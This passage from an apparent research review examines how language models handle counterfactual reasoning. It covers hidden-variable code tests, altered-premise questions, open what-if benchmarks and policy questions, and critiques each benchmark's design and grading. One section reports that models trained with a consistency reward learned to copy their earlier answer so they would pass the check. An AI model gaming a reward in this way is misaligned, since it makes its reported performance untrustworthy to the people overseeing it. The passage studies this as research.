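Suppose x was 10 and the function returned −4. What would it have returned if x had been 20? Only the last rule can have applied, so r − 10 = −4 and r = 6. With x = 20 and the same r, the function would have returned 6 × 20 = 120. A model that didn't work out r would be left with seven possible results, ranging from 22 to 160.

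Vashishtha and colleagues pair each question with an interventional version that has the same code but reveals r. Given r = 6, the model only has to run the code with x = 20. If it gets this version right but the original question wrong, it probably failed to find r.

Often more than one value of r fits the observed run. Suppose the function above divided its result by 3 and returned the remainder. With x = 10, it would return 2 whether r were 3 or 6. With x = 20, it would return 2 if r were 3 and 0 if r were 6, so the complete answer is "0 or 2". The researchers added remainders like this to their training programs because real evidence often leaves the hidden circumstances uncertain. They report exact match, which requires the full set of possible results, and F1, which gives partial credit. A model that answered only "0" here would score 0% on exact match and 67% on F1.

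They also wrote word problems with a hidden quantity. In one, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off the trays and an unstated service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. The task is to find what 11 trays would have cost. The 6 trays come to 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88 before the fee, so the fee is $0.50 per tray, and 11 trays would have cost $648.78. Because every charge is per tray, 353.88 × 11/6 gives the same answer without working out the fee. This shortcut fails when the hidden charge is a flat fee, as it is in some of the other problems.

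### What hiding the value costs

According to Vashishtha and colleagues, hiding r lowers the accuracy of strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 25 to 40 points. These are the exact-match scores of six models with r hidden:

| Model | If/else rules | Longer if/else rules | Three hidden values | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% | 9.0% |
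| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 73.0% | 41.3% | 58.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% | 77.9% | 47.9% | 63.1% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers write that QwQ-32B and o4-mini are nearly perfect when r is revealed but get less than half right when it is hidden. Their table supports this only for programs with three hidden values. On the other three kinds of program, o4-mini scored between 74.4% and 90.2% with r hidden. Most of the models without extended reasoning scored below 10% on loops with r hidden, although such models can score above 70% on the same loops when r is revealed.

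Hiding the quantity lowered scores less in the word problems. GPT-4o dropped from 93.1% to 68.6%, Llama 3.3 70B from 95.1% to 82.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 79.7% to 73.1%. None of the eight models tested lost 25 points or more.

Even in the programs, not all of the drop comes from failing to see that r has to be inferred, because finding r also takes extra computation. One of the printed loops runs for x rounds. Each round adds r and some other amounts to a running total, then subtracts 5 if that total exceeds a second one. With x = 10 it returned 36. No simple equation gives r, because the number of subtractions depends on r, but a model can find it by trying values. Setting r to 8 gives 35, 9 gives 36 and 10 gives 37, so r was 9, and with x = 8 the function would have returned 23. Finding r and then answering takes about four runs of the loop, compared with one when r is known. A model that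 got each run right 70% of the time would get all four right only 24% of the time, even with a perfect plan. This could account for much of the drop in the weaker models, but it explains less of the drop in o4-mini, which makes few mistakes when it knows r.

The programs with three hidden values have a different problem. The printed prompt gives no range for the hidden numbers, and one result rarely determines three unknowns. A solver may find several combinations that fit and have no way to tell which ones the answer key includes. The later training study by Dai and colleagues, which shares three authors with *Executable Counterfactuals*, lists the test among those whose questions don't always contain enough information. The scores of about 40% in that column are therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning.

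### Do larger models infer hidden values better?

Vashishtha and colleagues read the models' chains of thought and found three typical errors:

- Enumeration: the model lists possible values of r and runs the code for each of them.
- Arbitrary assumption: the model decides that the problem is too complex and picks a value, such as r = 3.
- Needless case-splitting: the model divides the problem into more and more cases and goes round in circles.

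They then had o4-mini rate each chain of thought from 1 to 5 on planning (whether the model inferred r before computing the new result) and execution (whether it calculated correctly). Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher on execution but not on planning. The 7B model (7 billion parameters) outscored the 32B model in planning on three of the four kinds of program, and outscored the 72B model on two. The researchers conclude that scale improves computation but not abduction.

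However, the planning score depends on a narrow idea of abduction. The instructions are for o4-mini to give a 5 only to solutions that set up an equation and solve it for r. The example of a 1 is a solution that begins by enumerating values without using the observed run. But trying values and keeping the ones that fit is also a sound way to infer r. It is the obvious way for the loop above, and it is quick for a function with seven possible values. If larger models enumerate more often, perhaps because they can do so accurately, they will get lower planning scores without being worse at finding r.

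The paired word problems provide a check that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of what makes a good plan. The last column below shows the score with the quantity hidden divided by the score with it revealed.

| Qwen2.5 model | Revealed | Hidden | Hidden ÷ revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.4% | 9.0% | 49% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 22.0% | 55% |
| 7B | 60.4% | 39.0% | 65% |
| 32B | 88.5% | 73.1% | 83% |
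| 72B | 79.7% | 73.1% | 92% |

On these problems, larger models lost a much smaller share of their accuracy when they had to infer something. Some of the larger models may have used the proportional shortcut, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that scale does not improve abduction. The results on programs give that claim more support. When Dai and colleagues tested the newer Qwen3 models on *Executable Counterfactuals*, the 4B model scored 59.3%, the 8B model 60.1% and the 32B model 61.5%.

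### Four stages scored separately

To find the weak step, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided the task into four stages: identifying the variables, drawing the causal graph, identifying the imagined change and working out its consequences. They tested seven models on 11 datasets of text, images, mathematics and code. At each stage they supplied the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that earlier mistakes would not affect the result.

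The models did well on the middle two stages, with F1 scores mostly above 90% for the graph, and they usually identified the change. But the graph scores mean little, because the models already had each variable's role as the action, the outcome or the mediator, through which the action affects the outcome. Most of the graph's arrows follow from the definitions of those roles.

Identifying the variables was harder, especially mediators, which the text often leaves unstated. Working out the consequences was also harder. GPT-5's F1 for the final outcome was 88.0% on CRASS, the set of short what-if questions, but 69.4% on Open-Critic, a set of programming tasks. Llama 4 Scout scored 63.5% on CRASS and 39.2% on Open-Critic. Most errors on CounterBench likewise came from computing the outcome.

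None of the four stages involves abduction. In the paper's example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 on an exam. With tutoring, the student would have studied 9 hours and scored 85. Yang and colleagues calculate the 85 from the tutoring, the resulting study time and the family's income, without using the 78. A student from a similar family who had scored 95 without tutoring would get the same answer, 85, which would mean that tutoring lowered the score by 10 points. The 85 is therefore a prediction for low-income students in general. A counterfactual answer for the first student would have to use the 78 to infer what else affected the result.

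Some of the reference answers are also debatable. In one case, a person runs a marathon and collapses, and the expected mediator is dehydration. One prompting method led models to answer "overexertion" instead. Yang and colleagues count this as an error because the text doesn't support it, but the text doesn't mention dehydration either.

The attempts at improvement still help show which stage matters most. In four of the datasets, giving the models tools for picking out variables, such as an object detector for images, raised the F1 for the final outcome by 1.2 to 4.2 points. Prompting the models to reason step by step about mediators and outcomes raised it by 3.3 to 11.2 points. Doing both raised it by 5.3 to 14.2 points, so most of the benefit came from help with the consequences.

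### A network that infers noise

A model could fail at abduction because its architecture can't support it, or because it never learned to do it. A 2025 study by Miller et al., in *Counterfactual Reasoning*, is evidence against the first explanation. It gave transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, a regression task in which each outcome is a function of an input plus noise. The network sees example pairs of inputs and outcomes, which provide information about the function, and one observed case. It then has to predict what the outcome of that case would have been with a different input and the same noise.

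The student's test score in the first section is a case of this kind, if results from other students serve as the example pairs. The network could estimate the noise for that student, or it could add the effect of the extra hours directly to the observed score. Miller et al. prove that for a broad class of functions, the counterfactual answer can be computed by transforming what the network has already been given.

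The transformers learned the task and could also do it for processes that unfold over time. Their performance depended on depth, diverse training data and self-attention, the mechanism that lets a network combine information from different parts of its input. Miller et al. also looked inside the networks and found that particular attention heads, which they call "noise abduction heads", were central to the counterfactual predictions.

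This task is much easier than inferring why a patient didn't recover, because it has a fixed form and the examples show what kind of function to look for. But the result means that transformers can learn to carry the hidden part of a case over into an imagined one, so it is reasonable to try training language models to do it.

### Imitation or reward

Vashishtha and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models in two ways, using only if/else programs with one hidden value. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The researchers collected solutions to 5,500 problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, letting it try each problem up to eight times until it got the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. It wrote 24 solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded those whose final answer was an exact match. The 7B model's exact-match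 scores were as follows:

| 7B model | If/else rules | Longer if/else rules | Three hidden values | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

Both methods worked well on the kind of program used in training. Only reinforcement learning also helped this model with loops. It was also the only method that reliably helped with the word problems, raising accuracy at all three model sizes. Models trained with reinforcement learning had the highest planning scores on every kind of program, and their remaining errors on programs with loops or three hidden values were often calculation errors.

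The improvement on loops is small in absolute terms. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model got about 8% of loops right, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 63.1%. Reinforcement learning was also not always better than supervised fine-tuning. On if/else rules, the smallest model reached 44.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 20.2% after reinforcement learning.

Vashishtha and colleagues also write that supervised fine-tuning lowers performance in most cases when the structure of the problem changes. Their program scores show little of this decline. With three hidden values, exact match rose for every model size, from 7.4% to 20.7% for the smallest. On loops, it rose slightly for the smallest model and fell by 0.5 and 1.2 points for the other two, which had scored under 4% before fine-tuning. The evidence that fine-tuning does harm therefore comes mainly from the word problems.

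### When reward has nothing to reinforce

Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. The 7B model got 13.9% of the if/else questions right before training. If every attempt had that chance of success, 24 attempts would include at least one correct answer 97% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some questions are much harder than others, but the model still produced correct answers that training could reward.

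Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, studied a harder task. Each question gives the model a causal graph with ten yes/no variables and all the probabilities, and the model must calculate the probability of an outcome. The counterfactual questions require abduction, and every answer must be within about 0.01 of the correct probability.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the two larger models, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on association and intervention questions. On counterfactual questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning at all three sizes. In the chains of thought they read, no model tried to infer the hidden variables, either before or after training. Adding instructions for doing so to the prompt made little difference. Before training, the 3B model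 attempted the calculations and usually got them wrong, but afterwards it often gave an answer without calculating.

Supervised fine-tuning probably didn't teach abduction in this experiment either. Lu and colleagues trained those models to output the answer without a chain of thought, and found that they often got close to the correct probability without matching it. We would expect this from a model that has learned to estimate the answer.

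### Broader examples

The poor transfer of supervised fine-tuning in *Executable Counterfactuals* may come from the narrow training set. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned models on 66,603 problems covering 18 types of causal question. The problems came as symbols, code and stories, and the counterfactual ones had hidden variables the model had to infer. None came from *Executable Counterfactuals*, yet scores on that test rose from 60.1% to 80.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 59.9% to 72.8% for Olmo 3 7B. So supervised fine-tuning can transfer to new problems, at least when the training examples are varied.

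When the same researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a narrower set of examples, adapted from CLadder, it improved on CLadder but fell from 60.1% to 36.6% on *Executable Counterfactuals*. In another experiment, they kept the number of training examples at 5,000 and varied their content. Training on only one of the three formats raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that format but by only 7.6 points on the other two. Training on a mixture of formats and question types raised it by an average of 23.7 points.

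High scores after training need a similar check for transfer. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 85.7% on reworded causal questions, including several types of counterfactual. OpenAI's o3 averaged 55.4% on the original wording. But Dai and colleagues point out that the training questions were constructed in the same way as the test questions. When they fine-tuned other models on them, Qwen3-8B rose to 69.6% on *Executable Counterfactuals*, but Olmo 3 7B fell to 54.1%.

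We don't know how much of the original gap remains in the best current models, because the strongest ones in the paired experiment date from 2025. Dai and colleagues tested a small 2026 model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 100 questions of each type. It correctly answered 68% of the questions about ordinary conditional probabilities, 58% of those about average treatment effects and 36% of those about counterfactual probabilities. Training on thousands of similar problems raised Qwen3-8B's score on counterfactual probabilities only from 20.6% to 34.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100 on Wang and colleagues' open-ended what-if questions, but this result is less relevant because those questions don't test abduction.

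### Changing a premise and changing it back

All these training methods need problems with known answers. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose double counterfactual consistency, a check that works without them. A model answers a question, changes one of the question's premises and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The third question is the same as the first, so the first and third answers should agree.

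The check can serve as a measure, as a reward in training, or as a filter that makes the model try again until its first and third answers match, which took about four attempts on average. Lin and colleagues tried it on six open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. Both the filter and the reward improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added condition. On programs with an altered string of text, they helped the Llama models but made the others worse. They helped little on ordinary school mathematics problems.

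Lin and colleagues want the measure to be independent of accuracy, so a model can pass with a wrong first answer as long as it repeats that answer at the end. A bigger weakness is that the measure doesn't check the middle answer. Suppose Tom buys 4 pens at $3 each, and a model answers that he pays $12. Asked what he would have paid for 5 pens, it answers $16, which is wrong. Asked about 4 pens again, it answers $12 and passes. A model that ignored both changes and answered $12 each time would also pass, without doing any counterfactual reasoning.

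The model can also see its first answer when it writes the third, so it can copy the first. Lin and colleagues found that copying becomes a problem when the check is used as a reward, and that training has to stop early to prevent it. They suggest generating the three answers separately where copying is a serious risk, but this takes more compute and still leaves the middle answer unchecked.

A model can fail the check for reasons largely unrelated to its answers. It has to write the changed questions itself, and in the failures that Lin and colleagues examined, it had often worded the reversal incorrectly. They interpret high accuracy with low consistency on school mathematics as a sign of memorisation. A model that solves the problems properly but rewrites them badly would produce the same result. A model can also pass every time without inferring anything hidden, because each question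 states everything needed to answer it.

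## What happens when a premise departs from the world the model knows?

Many of the tests so far describe a small invented world and ask what follows in it. People more often ask what-if questions about the real world. To answer one, a model has to set aside something it learned in training, keep whatever still applies, and work out the consequences.

### Addition in base nine

One early test was to change one rule of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, including two-digit addition in base 9. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries over at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 47, a model adds 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so it writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 83, compared with 82 in base 10.

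When GPT-4 worked step by step, it got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It could mostly use base-9 notation, since it gave the next number correctly 90% of the time. After 16 worked examples, its accuracy on the base-9 sums rose to 88.4%, so it could do most of them, but not reliably without examples.

The altered task may also be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which compares arithmetic in bases 7 and 10, notes that the same number of digits covers a different range in each base. Three-digit numbers go up to 999 in base 10, but only to the equivalent of 342 in base 7.

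In another of the 11 tasks, Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense but kept the logic the same, so a difference in difficulty is less of a concern. GPT-4's score still fell from 98.8% to 82.7%.

### Football tables with false facts

People often give a model a table and ask questions about it. The table may be newer than the model's training data or describe a hypothetical case, so the model should go by the table even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) tests this with two copies of a football database. One copy has the true records. The other has the same structure and transfer records, but with changes to facts such as clubs' countries, stadiums and players' dates of birth. The model is not told which copy it has, and the correct answer is always the one in the tables.

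In 61 of the 214 pairs of questions, the model only has to read one row of one table. In 79, it has to follow a link from one table to another. In the other 74, it first has to work out which rows matter, for example by finding a player's latest transfer before a certain date.

Suppose the altered tables put Arsenal in Portugal. If asked which country Arsenal is in, the model can read the answer from one cell. But to say which country a player moved to in their last transfer before 2025, it has to find the transfer, see that the buying club was Arsenal, and then look up Arsenal's country. At that last step it may write "England" without checking the table.

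| Model | One table, true | One table, altered | Linked tables, true | Linked tables, altered | Longer reasoning, true | Longer reasoning, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.9% | 84.8% | 77.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4% | 100.0% | 94.9% | 88.6% | 94.6% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% | 96.7% | 89.9% | 69.6% | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.7% | 98.4% | 92.4% | 72.2% | 59.5% | 44.6% |

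With altered tables, GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy didn't fall on direct lookup, but it fell 10.1 points on linked tables and 18.9 points on the longer questions. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar facts more as the reasoning gets harder. But GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of their ten models whose loss grew at each level. For six of the others, including the other three in the table, the loss was largest on linked tables. They say weaker models have less accuracy to lose on hard questions, but this doesn't apply to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which got 94.6% of the longer questions right with the true tables and lost only 5.4 points with the altered ones.

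The loss also combines two effects. A model that misreads a true table may still answer correctly from memory, but memory won't help when the table is false. Some of the loss may therefore come from the lack of this help, not from real-world facts overriding the table. Wang and Liu plan to measure how much memory helps by asking the questions without tables. They also read the explanations for changed answers and found that models often cited real-world facts, so overriding does happen.

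All ten models are small or low-cost, and Wang and Liu did not prompt them to reason step by step. A frontier model that works through the tables might do much better.

### Suspending one fact and keeping the rest

If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use this question to show that a model must drop the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. The correct answer is Italy, but a model that ignores the premise will answer France. A model can also apply a premise where it is irrelevant. If New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France, but a model that repeats the country in the premise would answer Canada.

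Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5, with reasoning on, yes/no questions about causes. Each began with an assumption:

- When the assumption agreed with common knowledge, the models scored between 90% and 100%.
- When it added something new, such as that excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, they scored between 60% and 75%.
- When it contradicted common knowledge, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

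The wording may explain much of the near-chance scores. In one example, the model has to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand and say whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The intended answer is presumably yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But the premise doesn't rule out rain's other effects, and the prompt encourages the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context". A model that answers no because too much water rots cacti hasn't clearly made a mistake.

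Newer models do much better on IfQA, another test with false premises. Wang and colleagues gave its short questions to six frontier models, and all six scored between 89.7% and 93.0%. IfQA dates from 2023, so the models may have seen some of its questions in training.

Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on an invented set of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with altered premises. The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise, which is right for the Paris question but wrong for the New York one. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of the fine-tuning examples had irrelevant premises. When the researchers instead mixed altered questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. So the architecture can support this kind of reasoning, but fine-tuning on a narrow set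 of examples taught the models a shortcut.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) mostly avoid disputed answers by asking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, this argument is valid because its conclusion follows from the premises, even though the conclusion is false: either some Siamese are not cats, or all cats are Siamese; all Siamese are cats; therefore all cats are Siamese.

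On valid arguments from six sets of problems, 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 72% accuracy when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, and the next section describes something similar in models' judgments of real policies. Doubting a false conclusion leads to the right answer when the argument is invalid, so the average loss across valid and invalid arguments should be smaller than 14 points.

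Joishy and colleagues found that adding steps to an argument hardly changed the gap, and that the argument's form mattered far more. The gap was small for simple arguments such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", but it exceeded 30 points for two forms that involve negation, including the one in the cat example. The finding about added steps doesn't necessarily conflict with GPT-5.4-Mini's results on the football tables. The extra steps in the logic problems only lengthen a chain of "if ... then" statements, while the longer football questions require sorting, counting or comparing rows. The models also reasoned step by step on the logic problems.

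Asking the models first whether the conclusion was true, and only then whether it followed from the premises, halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Putting both questions in a single prompt did not help. Much of the original error therefore seems to come from confusing "true" with "follows from the premises", since the models got more of the logic right after judging truth separately.

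### Scoring answers to open questions

Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench to test models on questions such as "What would have happened if smartphones had never caught on?" These questions have many reasonable answers, so a grader can't compare a response with a single correct one. They collected the 220 questions from places such as Quora, Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and the *What If?* section of the webcomic xkcd. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two.

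Wang and colleagues score the explanation, using GPT-5.4 for each step of the grading:

1. GPT-5.4 splits the answer into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever the answer presents one claim as leading to another. The result is a causal graph of the answer, not of the world.
2. It checks each causal arrow and decides, yes or no, whether the answer explicitly supports that link. The process score is the percentage of links that pass.
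3. It grades the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and acknowledging uncertainty. The rubric score is the average grade, converted to a percentage.
4. The final score is the average of the process score and the rubric score.

For example, if 13 of an answer's 20 causal links pass, its process score is 65. If the answer also averages 6 out of 10 on the criteria, its rubric score is 60 and its final score is 62.5.

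The table below gives the results for six frontier models. The last two columns show how many of the weak answers (those with a final score below 60) had each problem. An answer can have several problems.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | Causal gap | Premise drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 49.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 60.6% | 30.3% |
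| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 61.9% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 70.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 59.9% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 66.5% | 38.6% |

Causal gaps, where a link lacks support or a step is missing, were the most common problem for every model. In premise drift, the answer departs from the premise. Wang and colleagues also found that 37.0% to 55.3% of weak answers had a chain of consequences that broke up, 18.8% to 57.2% gave too little detail about how things happen, and 15.9% to 54.5% didn't meet the question's criteria. All six models did better on science and technology than on history and society.

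Prompts designed for counterfactual reasoning helped GPT-5.5 only slightly. CausalCoT raised its final score to 67.3, and CoIn raised it to 66.0. CoIn's gain was much smaller than the gain it gave older models on CounterBench.

### A smartphone question

Suppose an answer to the smartphone question includes these two sentences:

- "Because people would book taxis through an app on their way home, taxi ranks would disappear."
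- "Because smartphones never caught on, newspapers would have stayed profitable."

The sentence about taxis is a case of premise drift, because it depends on the phones that the question removed. The sentence about newspapers has a causal gap, because it leaves out how the cause leads to the effect. A better answer might be that people would have spent less of their spare time on social media, so advertisers would have moved less money out of newspapers.

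Both sentences state their causal link explicitly, so both links should pass the check for the process score. They can lose marks only under the rubric. An answer could get a perfect process score by clearly stating false causal claims. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures whether the answer supports its links, not whether the links hold in the real world.

A low process score is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 takes the links from the answer and is instructed not to add any that the answer doesn't state. If it followed that instruction perfectly, nearly every link would pass. When a link fails, GPT-5.4 probably read it into the text or the answer left it implicit. If an answer skips a step altogether, there may be no link to mark as failed.

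The checks against human judges raise the same doubt. In three human audits, between 88.7% and 92.3% of the arrows were valid, and so were more than 93% of the causal relations. Yet the models' process scores were only between 54 and 66, probably in large part because GPT-5.4 is told to answer no by default when it checks a link. Its process scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of people who scored answers themselves, compared with 0.92 between one person and another. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to apply the rule roughly as people would, but the rule is so strict that a score of 60 doesn't mean that 40% of the reasoning is bad. The rates of causal gaps are uncertain for the same reason, because failed links count towards them.

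The ranking of the models is more reliable than the scores. When Claude Sonnet 5 did the grading instead, the order stayed the same and the final scores changed by an average of 0.6 points. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than one point, and answers that merely restated the question scored 6.0. The ranking is nearly the same on a general index of model capability, with a correlation of 0.94, though only six models were compared. WhatIfBench may therefore measure general ability as much as counterfactual reasoning.

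### Should the past change too?

One WhatIfBench question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. Wang and colleagues print an answer that predicts a modest military benefit and a much larger effect on women's rights after the war. The answer averaged 5 out of 10 on the rubric. Its lowest grade was a 3, because it didn't identify an earlier change in American society that would have led to women flying in combat.

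When something is changed with Pearl's do() operator, everything that came before the change stays as it was. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, makes this a requirement. The model has to rewrite 2,377 short scenarios, each as if something had been different. It must change whatever the new premise would affect and keep everything else, including circumstances that the text only implies. This is closer to a formal counterfactual question than most open what-if questions are, because each scenario describes a particular case and how it turned out.

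In one scenario, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. If he had listened to classical music, the clouds should still have been there, because music doesn't affect the weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the coincidence as a cause and wrote that the sky stayed clear and he had a brilliant view.

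Other failed answers are easier to defend. In another scenario, steel with a high carbon content turns brittle and fractures during forging, and the model has to rewrite the story as if it hadn't fractured. Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the carbon content, which was wrong under CoBe's rules because whether steel fractures has no effect on how much carbon it contains. In the expected answer, the steel is still brittle but doesn't fracture. But nothing happens after the fracture in the original story, so the only way to add anything informative is to explain why the steel held. On WhatIfBench, explaining how the premise came about could earn a higher grade.

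Some of CoBe's expected answers also depend on a debatable reading of the story. One narrator is going to a morning ceremony at a temple, hears that parking nearby fills up early, and leaves home before sunrise. The model has to rewrite the story so that there is plenty of parking all morning. GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise, which counted as an error because the ceremony would still be in the morning. But most readers would probably assume the narrator left early because of the parking.

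### How strict is CoBe's judge?

Claude Opus 4.7 grades the answers on CoBe, and an answer is correct only if it meets every criterion for its scenario. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 itself 52.4%. Gemma-27B, a much smaller open model, scored 48.5%. The most common error was changing something the new premise would not affect. Scores differed little across three wordings of each request, and Raghavan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models did not simply misunderstand the request. But all three wordings leave open whether a rewrite may explain how the change came about, so the models may still have misunderstood that part of the request.

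Raghavan and colleagues also had three experts grade 100 answers from one of the models. The experts all agreed on only 65. The judge agreed with the majority on 77, and in 21 of the 23 disagreements it rejected an answer that most experts had accepted. According to the reported precision and recall, the majority accepted 67 answers and the judge accepted 48. If the judge made errors at the same rates on the frontier models' answers, most experts would accept about 70% of them, compared with the reported average of 53.9%.

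The researchers argue that the judge was often right to be stricter than the experts, because some of the disagreements involved specialist knowledge, such as how a catalyst affects a chemical reaction, and others involved misplaced connecting words. Some of these would be real causal errors that the experts missed, but a misplaced "so" or "but" may only be bad writing. Scenarios like the comet one, where two things go together without either causing the other, test causal reasoning more clearly, but they make up only 4.8% of CoBe.

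## How well do models judge and advise on real decisions?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a policy, so researchers have measured the effects of many policies by comparing people or places that had them with similar ones that didn't. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) turned 40 of these published findings into questions for language models. The policies range from a 1992 minimum-wage rise in New Jersey to fines for Israeli parents who picked up their children late from daycare.

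### Forty policies with published results

The questions cover 40 policies. Each policy's effect was reported in at least one peer-reviewed study and is prominent enough that the models' training data probably included it. For 14 policies, the model answers yes or no to a claim about the effect. For the other 26, it says whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly if the policy had not been implemented. Four models answered each question ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers. They got 98.7% of the yes/no questions right but only 69.3% of the questions about the direction of change.

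| Model | Directional | Directional, counter-intuitive | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |

The 98.7% means very little, because the correct answer to all 14 yes/no questions is no. A model that always answered no would score 100%. For the directional questions, "no significant change" is never the correct answer.

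For one prompt, Yanjie He made up a consensus, telling the models that some analysts thought the policy had made no meaningful difference. Accuracy on the directional questions was 34.2%, compared with 72.0% for a plain question, so one unsupported sentence was enough to move the models off many correct answers. A model that accepted the claim would have answered "no significant change" and been wrong every time. On the yes/no questions, accepting the claim led to the correct answer, and the reported averages imply that the models got more than 99% of them right. Testing whether models can tell a good claim of this kind from a bad one would require including some policies that really had no effect.

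Doctors' opinions seem to influence models in a similar way. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a model received the same medical cases with no opinion, an expert's opinion or a poor opinion. As the title indicates, its recommendations followed both good and bad advice.

### The daycare question

The daycare case comes from an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. When the centres started fining parents for arriving late, more parents arrived late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into something they could pay for. Although the experiment is famous, the models answered this question correctly only 39% of the time. Yanjie He concludes that the models have learned the result but can't use it to override the intuition that fines deter people.

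The question's wording may be an equally important cause. The question in effect asks what would have happened to late pickups if the centres had not introduced fines. The expected answer is "decrease", because there would have been fewer late pickups than with the fines. A model that has learned that the fines increased lateness must therefore reverse the direction, and will be marked wrong if it does not.

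The expected answer, "decrease", is also wrong on a natural reading of the question. Without fines, parents would presumably have kept arriving late about as often as before, so someone might well answer "no significant change". "Decrease" is correct only compared with how often parents were late after the fines began, and the question doesn't mention that comparison.

Both problems also affect policies with unsurprising results, and the models did no better on those. They got 68.2% of the obvious directional questions right, compared with 69.0% of the counter-intuitive ones and 72.9% of those that Yanjie He classed as ambiguous. One of the obvious cases is Tennessee's experiment with smaller school classes, which raised test scores. This result is very unlikely to be counter-intuitive to frontier models, so something else must be causing many of the errors.

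The errors fit this explanation. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease", the answer a model would give if it failed to reverse the direction. Telling the models that they were experienced econometricians lowered their directional accuracy to 53.3%, and 65% of the errors with that prompt were "no significant change". Yanjie He attributes these errors to excessive hedging, but a model that read the question in the natural way would give the same answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 72.0% to 93.1%. Such reasoning would help a model reverse the direction, though it could also help in other ways.

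### How much does intuition explain?

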